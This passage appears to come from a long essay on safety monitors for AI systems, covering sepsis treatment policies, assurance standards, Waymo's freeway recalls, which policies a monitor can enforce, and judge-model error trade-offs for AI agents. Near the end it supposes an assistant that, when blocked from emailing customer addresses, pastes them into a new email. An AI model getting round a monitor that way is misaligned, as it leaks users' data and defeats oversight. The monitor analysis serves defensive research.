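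This is a modest improvement, and the labels for which actions were unsafe are uncertain. By the researchers' definition, doctors acted unsafely in 54% of the cases of very low blood pressure. Some of those patients were probably dying, and their doctors may have chosen not to treat them aggressively. Other patients with unusual conditions may have needed what looks like an overdose. A monitor that strictly enforced the four rules would override good decisions in such cases, and a policy trained on the same rules learns to avoid those good decisions.

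*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, a 2026 paper, still relies on a penalty for excessive vasopressor use, although doses now vary continuously. The underlying problem remains. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a study in a simulated ward, notes that nobody knows the correct dose in sepsis. An AI that improves on current practice must sometimes disagree with doctors, who then have to distinguish a better recommendation from a harmful one, possibly without an explanation from the AI.

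### Assuring a learned component

Retraining with penalties is only one part of assurance. York researchers have set out a fuller method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which Festor and colleagues applied in part. It has six stages:

1. Scoping. Engineers analyse the whole system to find the hazards to which the AI could contribute.
2. Requirements. They turn those hazards into requirements that the AI has to meet.
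3. Data. They show that the training and test data are accurate, and that they cover the conditions the AI will meet.
4. Training. They justify the choice of model, inputs and cost function.
5. Verification. They test the AI against the requirements, using data that its developers have not used.
6. Deployment. They check that the AI still meets the requirements as part of the real system, with its real users.

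If a stage fails, the engineers return to an earlier one. They record their reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting.

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) shows what this involves for the sepsis policy. It lists 19 possible causes of a sudden dose change, only five of which lie in the AI's design and training. The others include a kinked tube, a nurse's arithmetic error and a doctor who accepts bad advice too readily. The paper proposes that doctors write down the dose they would give before they see the AI's recommendation, and then make the final decision.

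The study also shows that whether a system passes can depend heavily on how a requirement is worded. One requirement was that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice", but it didn't define "close" with a number. The modified policy made sudden changes in 8% of patients, compared with 3% for the doctors. The researchers judged that this met the requirement, though another assessor could reasonably have disagreed.

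*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) treats AMLAS as one part of a larger argument that also covers monitoring, backup systems and human oversight. The paper acknowledges critics who find little robust evidence that safety cases make systems safer. A review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan showed that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise.

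### What aviation and ISO accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned steps that justify confidence in a learned component. These steps must show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component performs well enough on new and slightly disturbed inputs. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why older methods are not enough. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests run. In a neural network, a single test exercises every neuron, so 100% coverage shows very little about how thorough the testing was.

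EASA's March 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or acts under their supervision. It applies only to models that stop learning before approval and excludes reinforcement learning, so it would not have covered a policy like the one for sepsis. In June 2026 the agency published a draft that adds reinforcement learning and systems that work with little or no human involvement, and it took comments until August (EASA, 2026). The agency's proposed detailed specifications from November 2025 cover only assistance and human-AI teaming (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). The industry standard on machine learning in aircraft was also late. Its drafting committee aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025).

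Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not accept learned components at first at the two most demanding assurance levels, which cover the failures with the worst consequences. The agency plans to revisit this limit as methods improve. The FAA has also begun with an easy case, a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, who can ignore the suggestions.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is similarly cautious. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety (the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly), sorts AI components by whether existing safety standards can cover them. It says known methods are not enough for the most difficult class. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for road vehicles, goes from requirements through data and testing to a safety argument, much like AMLAS.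 Neither document offers a way to show that a large neural network fails less than once in a billion hours.

### The objection about failure rates

Bloomfield and Rushby welcome work that makes AI more reliable, but deny that it amounts to assurance. They describe assurance of about one failure in a thousand as weak, one in a million as modest and one in a billion as strong. Careful data collection and training do not by themselves support any of these figures, and testing has the limits already described.

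The sepsis policy shows the size of the gap. If the modified policy had made no jumps in the 2,160 test patients, the usual statistical rule would give 95% confidence that it makes them in fewer than about one patient in 720, which is roughly weak assurance. Modest assurance would take about three million patients without a jump. The test patients would also have to resemble future ones, and the policy could still make other kinds of error.

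The objection is decisive for an airliner's flight controls but much less so for sepsis, because so many patients die under existing treatment. If an AI reduced deaths from 40% to 35%, a randomised trial with about 3,000 patients would probably detect the difference. Doctors might reasonably adopt the AI on that evidence, without any claim that it errs only once in a million times. Jia and colleagues intended their safety analysis to precede clinical studies, not to replace them.

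Some researchers hope to overcome the limits of testing with mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes three components: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the model. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such proposals speculative.

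That judgement seems right for sepsis. Even if writing the proof became easy, the model would still have to describe how each patient responds to each dose, and medicine has no such description. The proposal is more plausible where engineers already have a good model, but a verified envelope may also be enough in those cases.

### Partial trust

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum from not trusting the AI at all to trusting it fully, where a position depends on how much "credit" an assurance argument takes for the AI's own quality. They place themselves towards the sceptical end, but accept that perspectives from both ends are needed where a monitor depends on AI perception. Engineers faced a similar choice years ago about how much to trust off-the-shelf software of unknown history.

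Giving the AI some credit for its own reliability lowers the reliability required of the monitor. If the AI proposes a dangerous action with probability *p*, and the monitor misses a share *m* of those actions, one gets through with probability *pm*. To keep this no higher than one in a million when *p* = 1/100, the monitor may miss only one dangerous action in 10,000. If better training reduces *p* to 1/10,000, the monitor may miss one in 100, which engineers can test far more easily.

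But *m* may not stay the same when the AI improves. Suppose that in 100,000 decisions an AI proposes 90 sudden dose jumps, which the monitor blocks, and 10 plausible but harmful doses, which it misses. Retraining then removes 80 of the jumps. The AI's dangerous proposals fall from 100 to 20, but the same 10 harmful doses reach patients, and the share that the monitor misses rises from 10% to 50%. Patients benefit only because the monitor intervenes less often. Retraining would make treatment safer only if it reduced the errors that the monitor cannot detect.

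## The view that the system should operate only where hazards are known

If a monitor cannot predict every hazard in an open world, engineers can often limit the machine to places where it can. The AI and the monitor stay the same, but they no longer face situations they cannot handle. This approach does not suit every system, since nobody can choose, for example, which patients develop sepsis.

The reason lies in *F*(*x*, *u*), the set of states that might follow action *u* in state *x*, since the monitor allows *u* only if the fallback could recover from all of them. On a busy street that set includes a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, which in the earlier example held the car to about 14 miles per hour. Let *D* be the operating domain, and *F*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*, *u*) the set of states that might follow while the system is inside it. Ruling out possibilities can only make the set smaller,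 so

*F*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*, *u*) ⊆ *F*(*x*, *u*),

and the monitor allows everything it allowed before and usually more. On a road that pedestrians cannot reach, the car can drive much faster with the same brakes and the same monitor. The price is that it cannot drive anywhere else.

A narrow domain also makes the evidence better. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the choice of domain largely determines the hazards, so a narrow one leaves engineers fewer to work through. Test miles are also stronger evidence, because future trips will resemble past ones. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* mentions that driverless trucks already do a lot of the work at some mines and farms. The operator of such a site has far more control than a city does over who gets in the way.

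### The parts of a domain

An operating domain is a list of limits, and a system is inside its domain only while it meets all of them. For a self-driving car the list might look like this:

| Part of the domain | Example of a limit | How the car can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped streets, no freeways | Satellite positioning and a stored map |
| Speed | At most 40 miles per hour | Wheel sensors |
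| Weather | No heavy rain | Forecasts and a rain sensor, though the depth of a flood is harder to judge |
| Other road users | No pedestrians | A fence, or AI perception where there is no fence |
| Temporary conditions | No roadworks, no police directing traffic | Notices from the authorities if they send any, otherwise AI perception |

Conventional instruments can check the first two limits and part of the third. Unless someone changes the surroundings, checking the last two usually requires perception that engineers cannot yet assure.

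Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate changing the surroundings with a driverless shuttle bus. A shuttle that shares its route with cars and pedestrians needs sophisticated AI perception to locate them, but one on a dedicated, isolated track doesn't. On such a track, the monitor needs little more than the shuttle's speed and position and the position of any shuttle ahead, which wheel sensors and track markers can supply. Railways have long worked in a similar way, by dividing a line into blocks and letting only one train at a time into each.

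The safety argument still rests on some assumptions with the track. It now depends on the fence, which somebody has to inspect, and a tree can still fall across the track. But engineers are far better at assessing fences and trees than at assessing neural networks. The main drawbacks are that passengers have to walk to a stop and somebody has to pay for the track. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest considering such changes while a project is still a concept. That seems right, since a city that has already bought shuttles for ordinary streets is unlikely to build a separate track for them.

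### Micro domains

A self-driving car confined to private roads can't do most of what people want from it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose a less drastic restriction, in which the car may drive in several kinds of surroundings but has a different backup guard for each. They call these surroundings micro-ODDs, a term from earlier work.

In slow traffic, the guard might be a forward-looking radar that triggers emergency braking, since hazards are close and a hard stop from low speed is unpleasant but rarely dangerous. On a highway, the guard should detect hazards further ahead, using cameras with conventional image processing, and slow the car early instead of braking hard at the last moment. A single guard for both settings would have to compromise, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect specialised guards to provide better safety, fewer false alarms and gentler interventions.

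The design also needs a detector that identifies the current micro-ODD and selects the matching guard. Engineers have to assure this detector too, because the wrong guard may respond too late or not at all. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task looks fairly simple and might need no AI, or only AI simple enough to be credibly trustworthy.

Supporters of this view are probably right that a system can tell a highway from a city street, since it can use a map. Telling an open highway from one with a lane closed for roadworks is much harder. If the system mistakes the second for the first, a highway safety monitor that looks for obstacles would not make up for the error, because the closed lane may be empty for a long way before the workers.

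### Recognising the edge of the domain

Restricting a system to a domain where the hazards are known replaces many hazards with one, which is that the system may leave the domain. As with any other hazard, the monitor needs a definition it can check, a way to observe the hazard, enough warning and a safe response. The restriction helps if it is easy to detect when the system leaves the domain.

A self-driving car can stay within the area where hazards are known if the boundary is a line on a map, because it can determine its position and plan a route that never crosses the line. The best time to check the route is before departure, when rejecting the trip leaves the car parked.

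Temporary conditions are different because they can change the limits of where the system may operate while the car is moving. Fog can form, a river can flood, or a power cut can turn off the traffic lights, as one did in San Francisco in December 2025. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour that starts braking after half a second and slows at 5 metres per second squared needs about 99 metres to stop. If it slows at a gentler 2 metres per second squared, so that the traffic behind can react, it needs about 225 metres. To stop in time, it has to recognise a row of cones or a sign from at least that far away.

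Recognition may also depend on the AI that the restriction was meant to protect against. Suppose engineers decide that a car must not drive in construction zones because its AI handles them badly. If the same AI identifies construction zones, the car will drive into any zone that the AI fails to identify. Writing the restriction into the domain does not prevent this common-mode failure.

A more sensitive detector would miss fewer closures but raise more false alarms, and because closures are rare, the false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose one freeway trip in 10,000 meets an unexpected closure, and a detector recognises 99% of closures but also reports a nonexistent closure on one trip in 1,000. In a million trips, the car would meet 100 closures and miss one, and it would respond to about 1,000 closures that did not exist. If it responds by stopping in a live freeway lane, the false alarms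 could easily do more harm than the one missed closure. If it only slows down a little, they would do much less harm.

Even a system that correctly recognizes a hazard may not respond safely. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis because they might drive onto flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain by tightening weather limits and updating maps (NHTSA, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026).

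### The Waymo freeway recalls

Freeways seem a good choice for a restricted domain. They have no junctions with traffic lights, few pedestrians, and traffic that all moves the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby cite freeways as one place where self-driving is easier than on city streets. Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025, after years of autonomous freeway driving.

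The problems began in Phoenix the next spring, according to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In one event on 11 April and five on 19 April, Waymo's cars failed to recognise signs closing freeway ramps and drove past them into construction zones. Road crews had planned these closures in advance. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them.

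On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car with the second fault could detect the cones correctly and still drive between them to avoid another hazard.

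Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo owns the cars, so the recall meant updating their software. The first version of the report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the planned improvements only in general terms, and the 2 July version gave details. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones and to let remote staff help more if a car enters one.

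Slowing down on suspicion alone is a sensible response to the false-alarm problem, because slowing needlessly usually does little harm. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all the cars had the new software by 29 June. Passenger rides on freeways returned gradually from late July.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, citing the later recall's documents, that Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

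On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited two incidents. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break on Highway 280.

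In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to keep traffic behind it, so that people can remove debris or deal with a crash on the road ahead. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that no posted rule covers this, and that human drivers who have never seen a traffic break work out that they should stay behind. This is a very clear case of a domain changing around a moving system. The robotaxi was on a road it was allowed to use, and within a few seconds the police changed the rules for driving there.

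When the DMV announced the ban on 17 November, Waymo said that it had also paused freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. The second followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the software update for the junction problem on 6 November. At the end of the month it was still working on a remedy for closed lanes and keeping its cars off freeways, and no change had emerged by 5 December.

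### Fewer crashes and an imminent hazard

Waymo can reply that its cars are much safer than the human drivers they replace. Over 270 million miles, the company reports 82% fewer crashes that cause any injury and 93% fewer that injure pedestrians. It says the closed-lane events that led to the November recall caused no injuries or collisions. It also restricted its freeway driving in April and May, before any regulator ordered it to.

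The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering active construction zones, where people and equipment are present, despite corrective actions and earlier restrictions. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the ban will last until Waymo can show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

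These positions are compatible. Waymo's figures are averages over all roads and situations, and a car can be very safe on average while being dangerous in a situation that makes up a tiny part of its mileage. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence of safety. The November recall lists 11 closed-lane events, and by the usual statistical rule, 11 events without a collision would not rule out a collision rate of one in five. That rate would be intolerable for a car travelling at freeway speed among people on foot.

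Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in Sataua's article that Waymo's software has also changed since the cars drove many of those miles. A future update might fix the problem, but two earlier rounds of changes did not keep the cars out of closed lanes. NHTSA is also investigating whether another Waymo update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, because most of the violations came after the company said the fix was in place.

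The regulator was therefore right to ask for a change of domain and not just another update. Waymo's engineers certainly knew that freeways have roadworks, but the cars could not reliably recognise them. A car would have to recognise roadworks to obey a rule such as "no freeways with closed lanes", but it can obey "no freeways" by checking a map.

The cars still encounter roadworks on city streets, so the ban mainly makes mistakes less dangerous. A car at 65 miles per hour has almost seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25, and needs 99 metres to stop instead of about 18.

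There is also a safety case against the ban. Some passengers who can no longer take a Waymo on the freeway will drive themselves or ride with a human driver. If Waymo's cars are safer than humans on freeways overall, even counting the closed lanes, these people are now at greater risk. Whether they are is unclear, because the published figures don't separate freeways from other roads. Without the ban, some of the risk falls on road workers in closed lanes, who, unlike passengers, haven't chosen to use a driverless car.

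### Telling the car where the edge is

Some limits need not depend on what the car can perceive. Sierra Daily News reports that California's new rules let local emergency officials send manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone. Driverless cars already inside must leave, and others may not enter. A car can then check its map for the dangerous area, as it would for a permanent boundary.

Similar notices for planned roadworks might have prevented the Phoenix incidents, since somebody had scheduled those closures and could have sent out their locations. They would help less with a traffic break, which begins when a patrol car pulls onto the road. If a crew puts out its cones an hour earlier or one exit further along than the notice states, the car still has to rely on its perception. A car that detects it is inside a forbidden zone also needs a safe way out.

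Hogan expects companies to solve the remaining situations one at a time, through successive recalls. Bloomfield and Rushby are less hopeful about perception, because the difficult cases do not seem to become rarer as engineers consider more of them. If they are right, a company that starts operating in a wide domain and fixes problems afterwards will keep discovering new difficult cases when its vehicles encounter them on the road.

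### What a narrower domain costs

Freeway rides were a large part of what some passengers wanted. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, including Los Angeles County and Phoenix. A 20-mile trip takes 20 minutes at 60 miles per hour and 48 minutes at 25. A taxi that cannot use the freeway may be of little use to a passenger going to an airport. On surface streets, though, Waymo was still providing more than half a million rides a week.

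A narrower domain at least restricts service more openly than a cautious monitor does. Passengers learn before they set off that the car will not take the freeway, and they can make other plans. When a monitor intervenes, they find out in the middle of the trip, perhaps in a stationary car. A regulator can also read a domain restriction and check whether the company obeys it, which is much harder to do with a threshold in the monitor's software.

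In principle, engineers can impose the restriction before anyone is hurt. Waymo imposed its freeway ban before any reported injury in the closed-lane events, but only after its cars had entered closed roads or lanes at least 24 times since April. A company that strictly followed this view would have kept its cars off freeways until it could show that they recognised a row of cones.

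## How much useful behaviour a monitor must forbid

Keeping robotaxis off freeways prevents accidents in closed lanes, but it also rules out many trips that would have ended safely. A monitor that acts during the trip also blocks something useful with every false alarm. Ideally, a monitor would stop every violation of its rules and never block a compliant action. Computer scientists have worked out which rules allow this.

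### Rules that a monitor can enforce exactly

The theory treats a system's behaviour as a sequence of actions, and a policy as the set of sequences it allows. A monitor checks each action just before it happens and can stop it. The monitor is sound if it stops every violation (no missed hazards), and transparent if it never interferes with a sequence the policy allows (no false alarms).

In 2000, Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. These are policies that a system can break only at a definite point, after which nothing can put things right. One of Schneider's examples is a program that must not send messages once it has read a file. If it reads a file and then sends a message, no later good conduct undoes the violation. The sequence up to and including that message is a bad prefix, a beginning that no continuation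 can make compliant. Let *P* be the set of compliant sequences, *σ* any sequence, and *σ*<sub>*i*</sub> its first *i* actions. Then *P* is a safety property if, for every *σ* outside *P*, there is some *i* such that

*σ*<sub>*i*</sub>*τ* ∉ *P* for every continuation *τ*.

The monitor for this example has to track only whether the program has read a file. Once the program has read one, the monitor blocks every message. It misses no violations and blocks nothing that the policy permits.

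Some policies have no bad prefixes, such as "everyone who asks for a printer eventually gets it." However long someone has waited, the printer might still come free, so we can never be sure the policy has been broken. "The drone eventually delivers the defibrillator" has the same form, which is why a monitor cannot guarantee delivery by blocking actions.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves that a transparent monitor cannot enforce a policy that is not a safety property. Any such policy has a violating sequence in which, at each step, the actions so far could still be the start of a compliant sequence. The monitor therefore has to allow each next action, and so allows the entire violation.

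Policies about secrets fail for another reason. Whether the message "yes" reveals a secret depends on whether the program would have sent "no" if the secret had been different. A monitor observes only what the program does, not what it would have done with a different secret.

Engineers who cannot enforce the policy they want can enforce a stricter one. For example, a ban on sending anything after reading a file stops a program from leaking the file, but it also stops the program from sending an unrelated message about the weather. Schneider warns that a stricter policy may forbid harmless behaviour, and the extreme case is a policy that permits nothing. A monitor can be perfectly transparent with respect to the policy it enforces and still block a lot of behaviour that its designers did not want to forbid.

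### Clocks, pedestrians and payments

A monitor cannot enforce even some safety properties. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2013) distinguish actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. One of the two policies they compare forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or speed up time, but it can observe both and refuse logins until the three units have passed, so it can enforce this policy exactly.

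The other policy requires the system to make every requested delivery within three time units. This is a safety property, because a missed deadline can't be undone. But the violation occurs because time passes, which the monitor can't prevent. Basin and colleagues conclude that a monitor can enforce a policy only if it controls the action that makes each violation inevitable. Giving the defibrillator drone a ten-minute deadline therefore makes its task a safety property, but not one that a monitor can enforce.

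The same distinction explains much of the caution in a driving monitor. "Never touch a pedestrian" is a safety property, but a pedestrian can cause a violation by stepping in front of the car. The monitor controls only the car, so it has to act by the last moment at which the car can still avoid contact. In practice, it enforces a stricter policy of driving slowly past every kerb where someone might step out, which slows the car unnecessarily whenever nobody does.

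Schneider's monitors are easy to combine. Two running together enforce both policies, because his theory treats stopping a program as always acceptable. The fighter jet's ground and air collision-avoidance systems were harder to combine because a jet cannot stop in flight.

A more powerful kind of monitor, called an edit automaton, can also hold actions back and release them later. Ray's example is the policy that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. An edit automaton holds the payment until the confirmation arrives, then releases both. If no confirmation arrives, it never releases the payment. A monitor that must decide on each payment immediately risks a violation if it allows the payment, because the money may not be recoverable, but blocking it would also prevent the many payments that would have been confirmed.

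Holding an action back works only if the action is still useful when the monitor releases it. An email can usually wait for an hour, but a steering command that arrives two seconds late no longer has the same effect, so the ability to hold actions back adds little for cars and aircraft.

### An assistant that sends email and money

Ray applies the theory to AI agents that act through software tools. The running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for its user, under three policies:

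1. Never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
2. Never transfer more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day.
3. Send nothing after the user has revoked access.

A monitor can enforce the spending cap exactly by keeping a running total for each recipient and each day. If the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent a recipient $450 today, the monitor allows another $50 but blocks $51. The monitor needs a trustworthy clock, but it doesn't need information about what the money is for. The revocation policy is simpler because the monitor only has to record that the user has revoked access.

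Ray proves that a monitor of this kind can be sound and transparent for exactly those safety properties whose bad prefixes it can recognise with the memory and facts it has. But finding out what a set of rules forbids can be harder than enforcing them. If the rules use two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can decide in every case whether the rules would ever block anything. A program can decide this if the counters only go up, as in caps and quotas.

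The cap may be a poor policy even if the monitor enforces it exactly. A cap meant to limit fraud will also block a legitimate $600 rent payment. Because the payment breaks the rule, the monitor has made no error, but it has stopped the user from doing something useful.

The policy on personal data is also a safety property, because an email cannot be unsent. But no simple test shows whether a message contains personal data. "The patient in room 12 is improving" might identify someone to one reader and not to another. The monitor therefore has to rely on a judge, probably another AI model, to score each message, and the judge will sometimes be wrong.

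The user could replace this policy with a ban on all emails to people who are not on the list, which a monitor can enforce exactly. Suppose the assistant would send 1,000 such emails, 20 of which contain personal data. The ban blocks all 20, along with 980 harmless emails. A judge that misses 5% of violations and raises false alarms on 20% of compliant messages would let one of the 20 through and block 196 harmless emails. If one leak would be a disaster, the ban may be the better choice.

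### The best possible trade-off

Operators can make a judge stricter by lowering the score at which the monitor blocks a message. The monitor then misses fewer violations but blocks more compliant messages. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics, to show that this trade-off has a hard limit.

Let *β* be the share of violations that the operators are willing to miss, and *I* the information the monitor has before it decides. Ray writes roc<sub>*I*</sub>(*β*) for the lowest false-alarm rate that any decision rule can achieve using only *I* and missing no more than *β*. The best rule compares how likely the information would be if the action were a violation with how likely it would be if the action were compliant, and blocks the action when the ratio is high enough, choosing at random in borderline cases if necessary. Engineers can ask several models to vote, put the judge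 inside a larger program, or add another layer of rules, but the false-alarm rate cannot fall below roc<sub>*I*</sub>(*β*) unless these changes bring in new information.

A judge that Ray simulated gives a sense of the numbers. Its scores for compliant actions follow a bell curve centred on 0, and its scores for violations follow one centred on 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, which forces these choices:

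| Violations missed | Compliant actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 72% |

Long tasks make the choice harder because the judge can miss a violation at any step. Suppose an assistant proposes a violation at each of 20 steps, and the operators want a 95% chance of stopping them all. If the judge's errors are independent, it can miss no more than about one violation in 390. A threshold strict enough to achieve that would block 62% of the compliant actions in an ordinary task.

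The limit applies to a single decision made with fixed information. Giving the monitor new information, such as that the recipient is the patient's own doctor, can change the limit, but Ray shows that it cannot make it worse. Engineers who want fewer false alarms without more missed hazards should therefore first check whether the monitor already makes the best use of the information it has. If it does, they have to give it more.

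### Dangerous actions and unclear ones

A monitor may block an action because the action is dangerous, or because the monitor cannot distinguish it from a dangerous one. A count of interventions does not separate these cases, but they need different remedies. If a car is 40 metres from a wall and needs 50 metres to stop, better sensors will not make it safe to accelerate. If the monitor starts braking 77 metres away only because the road might be wet, a reliable way to detect a dry road would let the car travel 27 metres further before braking.

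Ray's tests on real AI judges suggest that the second kind can be very large. The judges scored 60 proposed actions, some compliant and some not, and Ray set each judge's threshold aiming to miss no more than 10% of violations. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, could meet this target only by blocking everything. A model with 3 billion parameters blocked 58% of the compliant actions on average, and one with 7 billion blocked 3%. The actions were equally dangerous whichever model judged them, so nearly all of the difference was behaviour that the weaker judge blocked because it could not distinguish compliant actions from violations.

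This test was small and fairly easy. In a harder one, 23 judges had to sort 97 acceptable instructions from 35 unacceptable ones without seeing the surrounding conversation. With the same 10% target, one of the better judges, a 9-billion-parameter model, blocked 78% of the acceptable instructions. The judges might have done better with more context, although Ray cautions that extra context improves the best possible judge, not necessarily the one engineers have.

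When Ray lowered the target to 5%, all 23 judges blocked everything, mainly because there were too few examples to set the thresholds. Ray set each threshold using half of the unacceptable instructions, which is 17 or 18 examples. If a threshold is just low enough to catch all 17, the next violation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so there is a 1 in 18 chance (5.6%) that it will score lower than all the others and be allowed. That is more than 5%, so the method can only certify a threshold that blocks every action. With 19 examples, the chance would have been 1 in 20, which meets the 5% target.

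The failure rates that safety engineers want require far more data. By the same arithmetic, certifying that a monitor misses no more than one violation in a million would take 999,999 examples of violations. Few operators have close to that many, and the examples would also have to resemble the violations that the monitor will meet. A monitor can therefore forbid safe behaviour because its builders have too little evidence that it would catch unsafe behaviour.

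### When hazards are rare

As with freeway closures, false alarms can far outnumber real hazards even when a monitor has excellent error rates. Suppose one proposed action in 10,000 is unsafe, and a monitor detects 99% of unsafe actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones. In a million proposals:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe actions | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 safe actions | 9,999 | 989,901 |

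The monitor blocks about 101 useful actions for each hazard it stops. More generally, if *q* is the share of proposals that are unsafe, *α* the false-alarm rate and *β* the miss rate, the number of useful actions blocked per hazard stopped is

*α*(1 − *q*) / *q*(1 − *β*).

When *q* is small, this ratio is large unless *α* is equally small. Making the AI controller safer therefore raises the ratio. If better training reduced unsafe proposals to one in 100,000, the same monitor would block about 1,010 useful actions for each hazard it stopped. The total number of false alarms would hardly change, but they would be harder to justify because the monitor would stop fewer hazards.

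A monitor that blocks 101 useful actions for every hazard it stops is still worth having if letting a hazard through is more than 101 times as bad as blocking a useful action. This is easily true for an assistant that might empty someone's savings account, if a false alarm only means that the user has to approve a payment by hand, but not for one that might book the wrong meeting room.

A monitor that blocks 1% of safe actions can often interrupt complex tasks because they have many steps. If a task takes 100 steps and the false alarms are independent, the assistant has a 37% chance of finishing without one. In a car whose monitor checks ten times a second, the same rate would mean a false alarm about every ten seconds. This is why Jackson and colleagues ask for monitors that are tolerant as well as sensitive, and why Uber's engineers held back hard braking in the car that crashed in Tempe.

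Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more hazards. Suppose the monitor's scores follow bell curves like those of Ray's simulated judge, but far enough apart that it stops 99% of hazards and blocks 1% of useful actions, as in the example. To block only one useful action per hazard stopped, the operators would have to set the threshold so high that the monitor missed 19% of hazards. In a million proposals, it would then stop 81 hazards, miss 19 and block 81 useful actions. Compared with the original threshold, it would miss 18 more hazards and allow about 9,900 more useful actions, which could be a good trade-off for emails but a terrible one for aircraft.

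A second check on the blocked actions can overcome the limit on the trade-off if it uses new information, for example by phoning the customer to ask whether a payment is genuine. If a human reviewer sees only what the monitor saw, the limit still applies to the monitor and reviewer combined. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of the 10,098 blocked actions would need about 168 hours to find the 99 real hazards.

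### What happens after a block

These calculations treat each decision as independent, but an AI controller may respond to a block. If a monitor stops an assistant from emailing a spreadsheet of customers' addresses, the assistant might tell the user that it couldn't send the file, or it might paste the addresses into a new email. The monitor would then have to judge the new email too, and could misjudge it.

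Ray shows that engineers cannot predict which of these will happen from records of an assistant working without a monitor. Imagine two assistants that behave identically when nothing blocks them. After a block, one always proposes something safe, while the other sometimes proposes a fresh violation. Suppose also that the judge gives every proposal the same score, so that blocking is the only way to be certain of avoiding a violation. The monitor then has to block once with the first assistant and twice with the second. If 90% of the proposals in question are harmless, it blocks an average of 0.9 harmless proposals per task with the first assistant and 1.8 with the second. The judge's error rates and the unmonitored records are the same in both cases, so engineers have to run the assistant with the monitor switched on to find the difference.

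A monitor can also forbid less if it keeps a record of the proposals it has blocked. In another of Ray's examples, an assistant makes a second proposal after the monitor blocks its first. All second proposals look equally risky on their own, but 60% are violations if the first looked suspicious, compared with 2% if it did not. When the chance of an unsafe outcome must be at most 5%, a monitor with a record of the first proposal blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per task. A monitor that uses only the current proposal's score and the attempt number blocks 0.86. This is consistent with the limit on the trade-off because the record gives the monitor new information.

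Ray measured the downside of blocking by running an AI agent on office, banking and travel tasks with and without a monitor, in 949 trials each.

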